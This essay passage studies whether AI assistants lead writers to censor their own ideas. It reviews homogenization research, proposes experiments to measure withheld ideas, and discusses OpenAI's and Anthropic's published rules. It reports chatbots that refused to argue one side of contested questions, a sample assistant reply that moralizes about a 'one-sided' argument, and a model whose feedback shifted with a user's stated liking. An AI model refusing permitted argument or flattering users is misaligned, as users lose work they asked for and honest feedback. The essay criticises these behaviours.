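If many people are dropping the same ideas, the ideas in their writing should become less varied. The largest study of this, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compares personal statements by 372,793 applicants to American universities before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The later essays used more varied words but less varied ideas. Sentences within an essay became closer in meaning, and so did the essays themselves. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, even when they considered many together, because the richer vocabulary outweighed the repeated ideas. An admissions officer could therefore like each essay and not notice that the ideas had become less varied across them.

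An earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports especially large shifts among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities. Other events may have contributed. For example, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions may have changed what some applicants wrote about. But controlled experiments by Moon and colleagues produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas when people used AI, so AI probably explains at least part of the change.

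AI probably made college application essays more alike through direct use. In a 2024 survey reported in The Hechinger Report's *Students try using AI to write scholarship essays with little luck*, about half of college applicants had used AI to brainstorm essays, and 47% had used it to make an outline. If thousands of applicants take their outlines from the same few chatbots, their essays will resemble one another even if no applicant imagines a chatbot's disapproval.

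Other evidence has the same limitation. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies of creative work and found that people who used AI produced more similar results than people who worked without it. The effect was small, with a *d* of 0.33 according to a conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). It was stronger for defined problems, such as improving public transport, than for open-ended tasks. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Indian and American participants wrote essays with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made it harder for software to tell which country a writer came from. They also made the Indian writers' vocabulary more varied and more like the Americans', so a group's writing can become more uniform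 even as its members use a wider range of words.

The broadest case for concern is an opinion article by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that models favour the most common patterns in their training data, which overrepresent rich, English-speaking countries, and that users then absorb these patterns. For example, after a model polishes someone's writing, the writer's politics, age or personality is harder to predict from the text. An earlier version with the same title (2025) comes close to the conjecture when it suggests that users may gradually adopt a model's way of framing issues "as normative". It also says that long-term studies of how people's reasoning changes are lacking.

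Chatbots could also affect someone who has never used one. Sourati says in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that if many people around him spoke in a certain way, "I would feel a pressure to align with them". But this pressure would come from other people, as in ordinary conformity, and it would reach the student only if her classmates had already changed how they argue.

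One large experiment found the opposite effect on variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) asked 844 people to think of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe. Participants first saw example ideas, either all from earlier participants or with a few or many from ChatGPT mixed in. Each answer then became an example for the next people in the same condition, in chains of 20.

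When all the examples came from people, the answers grew more alike as the chain went on. Seeing many AI ideas counteracted this, and the answers were more varied overall. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the effect was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. The answers were no more creative on average. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had been converging on each other's ideas and that the AI ideas interrupted this.

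The finding is consistent with the others if the effect of AI depends on what it replaces. These participants saw the AI's ideas alongside other people's, whereas someone who plans an essay with a chatbot may consult nobody else. The finding is less reassuring about inner critics, because an extra source of ideas gives people more to choose from, while an extra critic can only reduce the number of ideas they express, unless it replaces a harsher one.

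None of these studies isolates pre-censoring. Moon and colleagues could analyse only what applicants submitted, and many had probably used AI to write it. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed people ideas but gave them no reason to expect an AI to react to their own. Variety could fall without anyone holding back, and people could hold back certain ideas while the variety of the others increased.

### Whether holding back does any harm

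The law professor Neil Richards has made the best-known case for protecting ideas before people express them. The Christian Science Monitor's *What is intellectual privacy, and how yours is being violated* quotes him describing *intellectual privacy* as the ability to "read and think freely without surveillance". Without it, he argues, people become less willing to test new ideas or challenge common assumptions. He is concerned about governments and companies that record what people read and search for, and this concern applies directly to users who worry about who can see their chats. But the student's handwritten draft is already private, so privacy law can't help her if she censors it anyway. Richards's reason for valuing privacy still applies to her, because she too has become less willing to test an idea.

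In Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, Caroline De Cock, who runs a policy consultancy, compares talking to a chatbot with jotting thoughts in a notebook. She argues that chatbots that refuse to discuss certain subjects limit what people consider "thinkable". She cites tests in which chatbots wrote arguments for one side of questions about transgender rights and colonialism but refused to argue the other side. Commenters objected that companies are entitled to choose what their products say, and that anyone who dislikes those choices can run an open model on their own computer.

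The readers have a point, since a refusal doesn't stop anyone from thinking. It could restrict thought as De Cock fears only if users took it as a judgment on the idea, but Zheng and colleagues' participants mostly seem to have blamed the chatbot. De Cock would prefer chatbots to offer context and balanced viewpoints, which would give users more to think about. But that might not help the student, who crossed out her paragraph because she expected a chatbot to favor balance.

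The opposing view is that people should drop many of their ideas, including those that are false, cruel, or too weak to be worth a reader's time. A person who never imagined an objection would write worse papers and hurt more people. Tetlock's research suggests that anticipating a listener can make people think more carefully. Sourati and colleagues also accept that too much variety makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate, and that a standard language can reduce prejudice against speakers of nonstandard dialects.

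The ten-person example can support either side of this dispute. Suppose all ten people have thought of a false rumour that the librarian steals from the till. If each imagines a different critic, at least one person will almost certainly repeat the rumour, and that may be enough to ruin her reputation. A shared critic would prevent this half the time. So a shared critic helps when one speaker can do serious damage, and hurts when a group needs just one person to mention something it has overlooked. An argument about library funding is the second kind of case, because the other students can object to a bad argument once they hear it, but they can't consider one that nobody raises.

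John Stuart Mill, whom Sourati and colleagues quote, thought people could come to understand a subject only by hearing about it from "persons of every variety of opinion". If he was right, much of the harm of censoring an idea in advance falls on the people who never hear it. The writer may lose nothing, and the student may even get a better grade for her milder paragraph.

### Telling self-criticism from pre-censoring

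One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the writer would still drop the idea if she learned that the assistant approved of it. If the student realizes that many residents use the library for its computers and never borrow a book, her argument is weaker whether or not a chatbot approves, and she is right to reconsider. If her only objection is that the chatbot would call the paragraph one-sided, that objection disappears once she learns that the chatbot wouldn't.

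An imagined verdict is also poor evidence, because it can draw only on what she already knows, while an actual assistant might know something about libraries that she doesn't. Imagining the verdict may still remind her of a kind of mistake that assistants have often corrected in her work, which she can then check for, but a vague sense of disapproval gives her nothing to check.

How a writer revises is another clue, because useful criticism often leaves her with the same claim in a better form. The student could have kept her proposal and added a sentence about where people without computers would go. Instead she dropped the proposal and wrote about competing priorities. This clue isn't conclusive, because some objections are strong enough that a writer should abandon her claim.

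The test is harder to apply to a group. All ten people in the example might drop an idea for a reason that seems good to each of them and that they all picked up from the same assistant. Each person would pass the test, but if the reason contained a subtle mistake, nobody would be left to argue the other side and expose it.

The timing of self-censorship also matters. A cruel remark can hurt someone as soon as they read it, so its author should drop it before posting, but a weak argument in a private draft hurts nobody. The student could safely have followed Elbow's advice and ignored her critic until she revised.

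## How the effect could be measured

Researchers can't measure pre-censoring from finished writing alone. The student left a crossed-out paragraph behind, but if she had given up her argument before she sat down to write, her draft would look like that of a classmate who had never thought of closing the library. Researchers therefore need some record of what people had in mind earlier, and the usual ways of getting one miss much of it.

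### Unsent drafts, keystrokes and people's own reports

The largest study of withheld writing, *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013), counted how often people typed at least five characters into a post or comment box and then shared nothing within ten minutes. Over 17 days in July 2012, 71% of 3.9 million users did this at least once. Users held back 33% of the posts and 13% of the comments they began. Expected readers seemed to matter, since people held back 34% of status updates, which any of their friends might see, but only 25% of posts on a particular friend's page. Posts to groups had the highest rate, at 38%, although their readers were easier to picture. Das and Kramer suggest that people had more doubts about whether a post was relevant to a group.

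These percentages are probably too high. Someone who was called away to dinner and posted eleven minutes later counted as having censored herself, and Das and Kramer accept that their measure produced false positives. They also counted only what they call "last-minute" self-censorship. They distinguish it from earlier kinds, which matter most for the conjecture and might stop a person from articulating a thought, or even having it. Their method would have counted the student's paragraph if she had typed it on Facebook, but would have missed an argument she gave up on the bus before typing it.

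In *Endless feedback*, the cultural critic Rob Horning objects to calling any of this censorship. He argues that people work out what they think partly by trying to express it, and that calling this censorship treats second thoughts as suppression. The objection is fair to raise against Das and Kramer's 71% figure, because their study could not distinguish a suppressed opinion from an abandoned birthday greeting. Any measure of pre-censoring has to allow for the ideas people drop in ordinary revision. Horning also writes that Facebook kept the unposted text, but Das and Kramer say their software reported only that a person had typed something.

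Keystroke logs give more detail about the same late stage by recording pauses and deletions. However, the number of characters people erased did not differ when they expected ChatGPT to judge their captions. Pauses can also be ambiguous. A log might show a 40-second pause before a mild sentence, but the writer could have been suppressing a blunt one or looking for a word.

Researchers have to ask people about ideas they never typed. Das and Kramer describe a diary study by Sleeper and colleagues (2013), in which 18 Facebook users reported things they had thought about posting but hadn't. They had wanted to avoid arguing with, offending or boring people. Some posts didn't fit the image they wanted to present, and others were just inconvenient to write on a phone. Diaries like these can include ideas people had while doing something else, such as riding the bus, but only if they notice dropping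 the ideas and remember it later. Thinking aloud while writing relies less on memory, but it gives the writer a listener, which is a serious flaw when the study is about the effect of imagined listeners.

Questionnaires are cheaper and can reach many more people. In a survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users by Latzer and colleagues (2020), which Festic and colleagues summarize, between 20% and 45% of respondents, depending on the online activity, said that a sense of being tracked had inhibited them. Such answers show that people believe they hold back, but not what they left out, and people may be wrong about the reason, as the student might be if she was really worried about her classmates.

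### List experiments

Some people might be embarrassed to admit that they had dropped an opinion because of a chatbot. Survey researchers ask embarrassing questions using a *list experiment*, which lets people answer without revealing their individual views. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) describes one from a 1991 American survey. Interviewers read some people a list of three things, such as a higher gasoline tax, and asked how many, but not which, made them upset. Other people, chosen at random, heard the same list with a fourth item, a Black family moving in next door.

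The estimated share of people to whom the sensitive item applies is the difference between the two groups' average counts:

share = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

A list experiment could ask two randomly assigned groups how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group's list would include an extra statement, such as "I have left out an opinion because I thought an AI would object to it". If that group reported an average of 1.9 true statements and the other group 1.7, an estimated 20% of people would have left out an opinion for this reason.

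The calculation works only if the extra item doesn't change people's answers about the others, and if people count it truthfully. Counting truthfully is harder for someone to whom every item applies, because answering "four" reveals that the extra item applies to her. Researchers try to avoid this by choosing the ordinary items so that few people would count all or none of them.

List experiments also need many participants, since the ordinary items add noise and only half the sample sees the sensitive one. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. A direct question can therefore come closer to the truth even if some people lie. With 1,000 participants, a list experiment is better only if lying distorts the direct answer by more than 5.6 percentage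 points, according to the corrected figure in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. With 2,000, the threshold is 3.9 points. When Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions, the distortion was typically below 10 points, and on some subjects it was close to zero.

A more basic problem is that a list experiment hides a person's answer only from the interviewer, so it can't help if she hasn't noticed that she holds back or doesn't want to believe that she does.

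Blair and colleagues also offer a theory that helps explain why a private draft is a hard case. They argue that people distort an answer only when they have somebody in mind who they think could learn the answer and prefers a particular one, and they expect to suffer in some way for not giving it. An assistant that will never see a handwritten draft can't learn what is in it, so by this reasoning the student should have written freely. But they add that the somebody can be the person answering, who always knows what the answer was. If the student had adopted the assistant's supposed standards as her own, she could therefore have censored the draft to satisfy herself. The theory is about survey answers, so applying it to essays is a guess.

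### An experiment that separates having an idea from writing it

People who write less for an AI may think of fewer ideas, or may think of just as many and leave some out. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on a similar question about human audiences, which is whether having to justify their views changes how people think or only what they say they think. An experiment could distinguish between the two for AI readers by collecting people's ideas before they write for the AI.

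1. Everyone gets the same contested question, such as whether a town should close its library, and spends five minutes privately listing every idea that comes to mind.
2. Everyone then writes an essay without an assistant, with enough time and space to include the whole list.
3. People who don't know which group a writer was in mark which of the listed ideas appear in the essay.

Researchers could ask participants to list ideas, and randomly assign them to have an AI reader, a human reader or no reader. They would tell half of the participants with a reader about it before they start listing, and the other half only after they finish, which makes five groups.

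Both parts of the design have precedents. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) had people read how strangers had answered a personality test and predict the strangers' other answers. Some learned before reading that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned it afterwards, and some never had to. Those who knew in advance formed more complex impressions, so the timing of the announcement can matter. Tetlock and colleagues had people list their thoughts privately in their 1989 experiment, though they didn't vary when people heard about the listener. Two judges sorted those thoughts into liberal, conservative and neutral, and their close agreement (a correlation of 0.90) suggests that coders can do this reliably.

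That experiment also shows why people have to list their ideas before they write the essay. Most participants were liberal, and those who had already stated their opinions listed more liberal thoughts (2.16 per issue on average) than those who hadn't (1.72). They were apparently collecting reasons for what they had just said. People who listed their ideas after writing an essay might also collect reasons for what they had written, and forget the ideas they had left out.

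The main result is the withholding rate, the share of listed ideas that don't reach the essay:

*W* = 1 − (ideas written ÷ ideas listed)

The numbers in this table are invented to show how it works.

| Expected reader | Ideas listed | Ideas written | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| AI, announced after the listing | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| AI, announced before the listing | 6 | 3 | 50% |

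People with no reader still leave out a quarter of the ideas they list, perhaps because some are weak or repetitive. This is the ordinary revising that Horning defends, and only withholding above 25% could be an effect of the reader. The people who heard about the AI after the listing had already listed eight ideas, so the AI can't have affected that number. They wrote four, compared with the six written by people with no reader, because they left more out.

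Those who knew about the AI from the start wrote three ideas, half as many as people with no reader. They listed fewer ideas, and they also used a smaller share of those they listed:

3/6 = (6/8) × (0.50/0.75) = 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50

The first fraction compares how many ideas people listed. The second compares the share of those ideas they included in their essays, which was 50% with the AI reader and 75% without one. In this example, the AI reader reduced the number of ideas people came up with by a quarter and the share they expressed by a third. A researcher who saw only the essays would find three ideas with the AI reader and six without one, but couldn't tell how much of the loss happened before anyone began writing.

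*W* doesn't show why ideas are missing. People might be making less effort for a machine, as Schlund and Zitek's students may have done when they listed fewer theme park attractions. Researchers could ask participants at the end how they think an assistant would react to each idea on their list. Pre-censoring should mainly remove ideas that people expect the assistant to dislike, while low effort should remove ideas of every kind. If the groups with a human reader withhold the same ideas, people are responding to having any reader, rather than to AI in particular.

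Coders would also have to decide what counts as including an idea in the essay. Mentioning "competing priorities" doesn't count as proposing to close the library, but many cases would be less clear, so they should also rate how strongly the student states each idea. They should separately count ideas that appear in the essay but not on the student's list. Otherwise, someone who listed four ideas and wrote about six would have a withholding rate of −50%.

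### Testing for an internalized audience

Even a clear result from that experiment would come from people who had just been told about an AI reader, whereas the student didn't expect one. To test whether using an assistant affects writing like hers, researchers would have to vary how people use assistants over several weeks, then have them list ideas and write without an assistant, with no mention of any reader.

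*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) shows that researchers can control people's use of AI for two weeks. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They assigned some to stop for two weeks and the others for only a day. Everyone had agreed to stop for the same rate of pay, so the two groups should have been similar to begin with. The researchers were studying loneliness, but they could have added a private writing task at the end.

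Taking assistants away is a poor test of internalization, however. If people still withhold ideas because they imagine how an absent assistant would respond, two weeks without the real one may not be enough to end the habit. Both groups might then withhold the same ideas, and the result would look the same as if assistants had no effect. A more informative study would recruit people who rarely use assistants and give half of them one for two or three months. Such people are becoming harder to find, and those who remain may have avoided AI because they dislike it, which would make them less likely to care about its approval.

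Researchers could also give every participant an assistant but vary what it seems to approve of. One version could welcome blunt arguments, and the other could regularly call them one-sided. Both groups would get equal practice at writing with AI, so a loss of skill or a general habit of relying on it shouldn't make them differ. If people who had used the critical version later omitted blunt arguments from their private essays more often than the other group, but omitted other ideas equally often, the assistant's apparent preferences would be the likely cause. Researchers would still have to check that it hadn't simply persuaded people that blunt arguments are bad. They could ask participants to rate how sound each idea on their list was, since pre-censoring would mean leaving out ideas they still thought were sound.

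The hardest part is collecting private writing without becoming an audience for it. Participants could write on paper at home, compare the essay with the list themselves and report only the number of ideas in each. Some would count carelessly, so researchers could later ask a few participants for permission to read the pages. Researchers couldn't have an AI model do the comparison on each participant's computer if participants knew about it, because they would again be writing for a reader. A second essay a month later, after everyone had stopped using the assistants, would show whether any difference lasted.

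### Outages, bans and new features

When a company or government changes people's access to AI, researchers can study what happens next without assigning people to groups. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions that kept ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks, though people could get around the block. Shorter outages happen often.

An outage should affect the heaviest users of assistants most, so a useful study would compare their writing with that of light users before, during and after it. The study would have the same problem as the deactivation experiment. The text that the assistant used to supply would disappear at once, but people would still imagine the assistant reading their work. Researchers could therefore learn how much of a change in writing came from direct help, but not whether the rest came from this imagined reader, because many other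 things could also have changed since people began using AI.

Diaries could measure part of the effect. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers went without language models and recorded each prompt they would have entered, how they felt, how they managed the task instead, and any benefits of working without the models. Researchers could use a similar diary to ask participants whether they had written anything they would usually have left out. The question would suggest an answer, so researchers should put it at the end and also ask whether participants had left out anything they would usually have written.

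The arrival of a new tool can serve the same purpose as an outage. The petition website Change.org added an AI writing tool in 2023, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the change to estimate the tool's effect on the wording and success of petitions. That comparison covers petitions published while the tool was available. To test for carry-over, researchers would need to follow the same people to a site without one. They would still see only the petitions that people decided to publish, a problem that private lists are meant to solve.

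### What could mislead researchers

Participants who guess that an experiment is about self-censorship may hold back because they think they should, or deliberately avoid holding back. Festic and colleagues asked unrelated questions to make their cover story about news reading more convincing. Researchers running a writing experiment could describe it as a study of note-taking, then ask all participants at the end what they thought it was about.

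People may also hold back from an AI because they distrust the company that runs it. Researchers could test this by truthfully telling some participants that the AI runs on a computer without an internet connection and that the researchers will delete every essay after grading. If withholding falls to the level in the group with no reader, people were probably worried about who else might see their writing. If it stays high, it is more likely that they cared about the AI's reaction.

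Participants may not feel that the list is private, even if researchers promise to send it to another institution for analysis, as Tetlock and colleagues did. In the worked example, the drop from eight listed ideas to six could therefore mean that people still thought of eight ideas but left two off the list. Letting participants keep their lists would reduce this uncertainty, but no method would remove it completely.

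Making a list could also weaken the effect. Deutsch and Gerard found that people conformed less after writing down their own answer. Someone who has just listed "close the library" may be more willing to defend the idea than someone who has only thought of it. Another group could write for the AI without making a list first. If their essays contained fewer ideas than those of people who had made one, the list probably either made people bolder or reminded them of points they would have forgotten.

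Researchers may want to know whether the missing ideas were the original ones. It would be safer to have people judge this than an AI, although people cost more. Almog and colleagues paid $11.67 to have ChatGPT grade every caption and $6,480 for three graduate students, who took an average of 54 hours each. ChatGPT and the students disagreed about which group had written better captions. An AI judge may also favour writing that resembles its own, as Tutone and colleagues' judge seemed to. If people who expect an AI reader imitate its style, such a judge could rate their ideas as highly original and hide the loss that researchers were looking for. Human judges could score each idea from a plain one-sentence summary, which removes the style. Researchers could also count how many participants listed the same idea, since a rare idea is original in at least one sense, whoever judges it.

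Finally, some participants will use a chatbot even when asked not to. Only 13 of the 208 people in the caption experiment admitted using a tool like ChatGPT when asked directly. Almog and colleagues then offered a dollar to anyone who correctly predicted whether AI-detection software would flag their work, and 29 predicted that it would. Requiring handwritten answers makes copying more tedious but doesn't prevent it.

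### How many people it would take

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to be able to find. They usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning that if the effect is real and of that size, they have an 80% chance of detecting it. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from aiming for 80% power. For a *d* of 0.25, the formula gives 251 participants per group. The test researchers normally use requires slightly more, 253 per group or 506 altogether. If a fifth of participants might drop out, researchers should recruit about 630.

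The difference in *W* that a given *d* represents depends on how much withholding rates vary between people. If the rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a *d* of 0.25 is a difference of five points, or less than half an idea on a list of eight. The 25-point difference in the invented example would then be a *d* of 1.25, much larger than any effect researchers have found with announced AI judges.

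Halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the number of people a study needs. Detecting an effect as large as the one on how analytical applicants say they are (*d* of 0.4) would take about 200 people, and detecting one as small as the drop in comfort that Festic and colleagues found (0.13) would take about 1,860. Festic and colleagues detected it with fewer than half that many because each person served as their own comparison. A study of self-censorship could do the same by having each person write several essays for different readers, but participants would soon work out what the study was about.

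Some of the most interesting questions need even more people. Testing whether an AI reader has a larger effect on heavy users of assistants than on light users requires comparing two differences. Detecting a gap of 0.25 between them takes about 2,000 people, four times as many as a single comparison. An internalization test of that size, with each participant using an assigned assistant for months, would be expensive.

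*How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter on statistical power, warns that small samples can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a treatment doesn't work. With 50 people in each group, a study would miss a true effect of *d* = 0.25 about three times in four. A small pilot study is useful for finding out whether participants understand the instructions, but its estimate of the effect is too imprecise to use in choosing the main study's sample size.

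### Results that would count against the conjecture

Researchers should say in advance which results would change their minds, because the conjecture is vague enough to fit almost any single result. They also need to distinguish failing to find an effect from showing that it is small. With 253 people in each group and an estimated effect of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.17 standard deviations, which would rule out larger effects but not smaller ones.

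If people told that an AI would read their work listed as many ideas as people with no reader, and wrote up as many of them, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture, because it would be odd for an imagined assistant to inhibit people when a real one doesn't. If people with an AI reader did withhold more ideas, but were no more likely to withhold the ones they expected it to dislike, the result would suggest a general loss of effort or interest rather than pre-censoring.

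The conjecture's distinctive claim would fail if people withheld ideas when told an AI would read their essays, but months of using an assistant did not change what they wrote in private. They would then be adjusting to a reader they expect, as people have always done. If their private essays did change, but the changes were unrelated to what each person thought the assistant disliked, that would point to habit, copying or lost practice.

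After months with an assistant, people might instead list more unpopular ideas and keep more of them in essays that nobody will read. In that case, having an assistant in mind would be making them bolder.

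## How assistants could avoid becoming the standard for acceptable ideas

Developers decide much of what users see of an assistant's preferences, such as how often it praises them and whether it objects to opinions nobody asked it to assess. They could try to keep the assistant from becoming the standard for acceptable ideas without waiting for long experiments to show how often this happens. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish relevant rules, but these cover what happens in a conversation, not what users write afterwards.

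### What the two companies ask of their assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives more detailed rules. The October 2025 version forbids an assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, whether by leaving out viewpoints or by refusing to discuss controversial topics. OpenAI's reason is that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should usually set out the laws, norms and perspectives without taking a side, but say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

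If a user asks for the case for one side, the assistant should generally write it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user requests an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. The approved reply makes the argument, while the reply marked as a violation refuses because such a limit might harm cities. OpenAI wants the assistant to give feedback as "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise". It also discourages moralizing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, which the assistant should write without first asking the user to answer ethical questions.

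OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what a model can do. The notes list no change to the rules on neutrality or flattery.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In a passage quoted by the blog post *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, the company says it wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. *Claude's Constitution*, a set of notes on the document, lists among its honesty requirements avoiding "epistemic cowardice", or giving vague answers just to avoid controversy. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude not to flatter users or lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, and to encourage independent thinking over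 reliance on Claude.

If assistants behaved as these documents intend, the student would have little reason to expect a reprimand for wanting to close a library.

### How far the models comply

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of whether its models comply with its Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover every policy section. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some of the improvement may have come from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, and AI judges may favour replies like their own.

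These rates combine everything from formatting to safety, so they don't show how often a model moralizes or flatters. The conversations are also short and simple, while users would learn an assistant's tastes over hundreds of exchanges. In Naveed and Fain's less encouraging tests, GPT-5.4-mini's feedback on the same piece of work depended heavily on whether the user claimed to like it, which OpenAI's rule against sycophancy should prevent. OpenAI accepts that its models don't yet fully follow the document, partly because training can lag behind it or accidentally produce other behavior. According to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic also evaluates Claude against that document and aims to be open about where the two differ.

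### One argument and two replies

Suppose the student shows an assistant her argument after all. She types: "This is rough. The town should close the library and spend the money on buses. Only 9% of residents borrowed a book last year, but everybody needs to get around. People who defend the library just like the idea of having one. I want to persuade the council. What should I fix?"

In one possible reply, the assistant acts as a judge: "This is an interesting perspective, but it's quite one-sided. Libraries are vital community spaces, and borrowing figures don't tell the whole story. It's also unfair to dismiss people who value the library. A more balanced piece would recognize the importance of both services. Would you like me to rewrite it that way?"

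Another reply is just as critical: "The 9% figure is the weakest part. It leaves out people who come to use the computers or to study, so a councillor who knows how many visits the library gets could easily dismiss your argument. I would find that number first. The proposal should also say what the money would buy, such as how many extra buses and on which routes. The line about the library's defenders is a guess about their motives, and any of them on the council will probably stop listening there. You can make these changes without softening the proposal."

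Both replies object to the borrowing figure and to the remark about the library's defenders, and the second is harsher about the figure. But the first judges her argument by a standard she didn't choose, and "one-sided" doesn't give her a specific claim to check. If she received many replies like it, she could reasonably expect the same complaint about her next blunt argument. If she accepted the rewrite, it would probably also add the paragraph about competing priorities. She learns from the second reply that borrowing is a poor measure of how many people use a library. If she remembered that while writing alone, she would have a better reason to revise than fear of disapproval.

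### Waiting before giving an opinion

An assistant could ask for the user's own view or draft before offering its own. This might prevent some self-censorship, because the user would put the idea into words before seeing any reaction to it. Committing to an answer first helped Deutsch and Gerard's participants resist the group. One of OpenAI's examples uses the opposite order. When a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, an approved reply summarizes the arguments on both sides and then asks, "What's your take on it?", so the user learns which arguments the assistant considers worth mentioning before answering.

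Asking users for their own views first takes time and would irritate someone who only wanted a bus timetable. It could also make people stubborn, as stating an opinion first seemed to do in Tetlock's research. A more basic problem is that a user may already have censored her draft because she knew the assistant would read it. The assistant could suggest that she first list her points somewhere else and keep the list.

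An assistant could also avoid judging a writer's ideas unless she asks it to. If she asked it to shorten a paragraph, it would do so without commenting on her politics. She would then have less evidence of what it approves of. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on apologies showed that verdicts can affect what people write.

The drawback is that users sometimes need criticism they didn't request. OpenAI's honesty rules suggest when to offer it, because they classify deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying. An assistant shortening the student's paragraph could leave out its opinion of library closures, but it should still mention that the 9% figure doesn't count visits.

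### Making clear what the criticism is for

When a user wants criticism, the assistant can tie it to her goal. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about a one-sentence definition of the electoral college and says it seems "kind of bad". The approved reply calls it accurate and probably good enough for a quick explanation, then lists what a fuller one might include. The user learns which definition suits which purpose, and this helps her later work more than knowing what the assistant likes. People may also feel less controlled by an evaluation meant to help them. Participants in Schlund and Zitek's telephone sales study expected that they would.

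However, a user's goal can bring in somebody else's standard. If the student had said she wanted a good grade, the assistant might have advised her to be more balanced because teachers reward balance. She would then be adjusting to her teacher's standard, with the assistant's help. Some goals are also bad, and an assistant shouldn't advise a person on how to make a message more hurtful.

When a criticism or refusal doesn't follow from the user's goal, the assistant could state whose standard it is applying, such as a journal's style guide, a law or its developer's policy. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks why the assistant won't help write erotica. The approved reply attributes the limit to OpenAI's current policy and mentions that the company was considering a change. A reply that defends the restriction as simply right counts as a violation.

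This could stop users from treating the assistant as a guide to what people in general accept. Under Penney's theory, treating it that way is what would make them conform. Goergen and colleagues' writing exercises also showed that beliefs about an AI's tastes can change quickly. But users may ignore such statements, just as flattery still influenced users who had read a warning about it. The assistant could also be wrong about its reasons, since a model's explanation of a reply may not match what produced the reply.

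An assistant could show the student that more than one position is open to her by offering several serious ones, such as closing the library, keeping it, or moving it into a school. A well-argued case for closure might embolden her, as a single ally did for Asch's participants. But she already thinks the assistant favours balance, and it would confirm her guess if it answered every blunt argument with a survey of alternatives. It would be better to offer alternatives when she wants them and to state each at full strength. Where there is no reasonable opposing view, OpenAI wants a direct answer without "false neutrality".

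### Refusals and variety

OpenAI asks that refusals avoid "being judgmental, condescending, or shaming the user for asking". If an assistant declined to write a novelist's poisoning scene without judging her, she would have less reason to think she shouldn't have imagined it. Explaining the refusal should help a little, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

Refusing without judgment has limits, because some refusals are judgments. OpenAI's assistant should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks, but not for someone who wants to build one, even though the formula is the same. OpenAI explains that helping someone with illegal intent would be "an implicit endorsement" of the plan. Few people would object to disapproval in that case. Refusing without judgment makes more sense for fiction, or for a legal request that happens to fall under a company's policy.

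Finally, an assistant could vary its responses across users. This wouldn't necessarily make any individual less inclined to hold back, but it could stop everyone from imagining the same critic. Suppose ten people have the same unusual idea, and a developer randomly gives each of them one of five versions of an assistant. Each version independently leads its users to reject the idea with probability one half. If *k* of the five versions do so, the chance that all ten people have one of them is (*k*/5)¹⁰. Averaging over the 32 equally likely combinations of verdicts, the chance that all ten drop the idea is

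(1/32) × [1 + 5(4/5)¹⁰ + 10(3/5)¹⁰ + 10(2/5)¹⁰ + 5(1/5)¹⁰] ≈ 0.05

That is about 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 2 if they all have the same version. Actual versions would probably agree more often than this, especially if they came from the same underlying model, so the benefit would be smaller.

Variety in assistants' responses can also be unfair. OpenAI wants an assistant to give the same proof the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria, and users would rightly object if their grades depended on which version of an assistant they got. Developers could vary the questions an assistant asks and the objections it raises first, while keeping facts and grading standards the same. Sycophantic assistants already give different users different verdicts, but they do it by telling people what they want to hear.

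### AI readers and the writer's own voice

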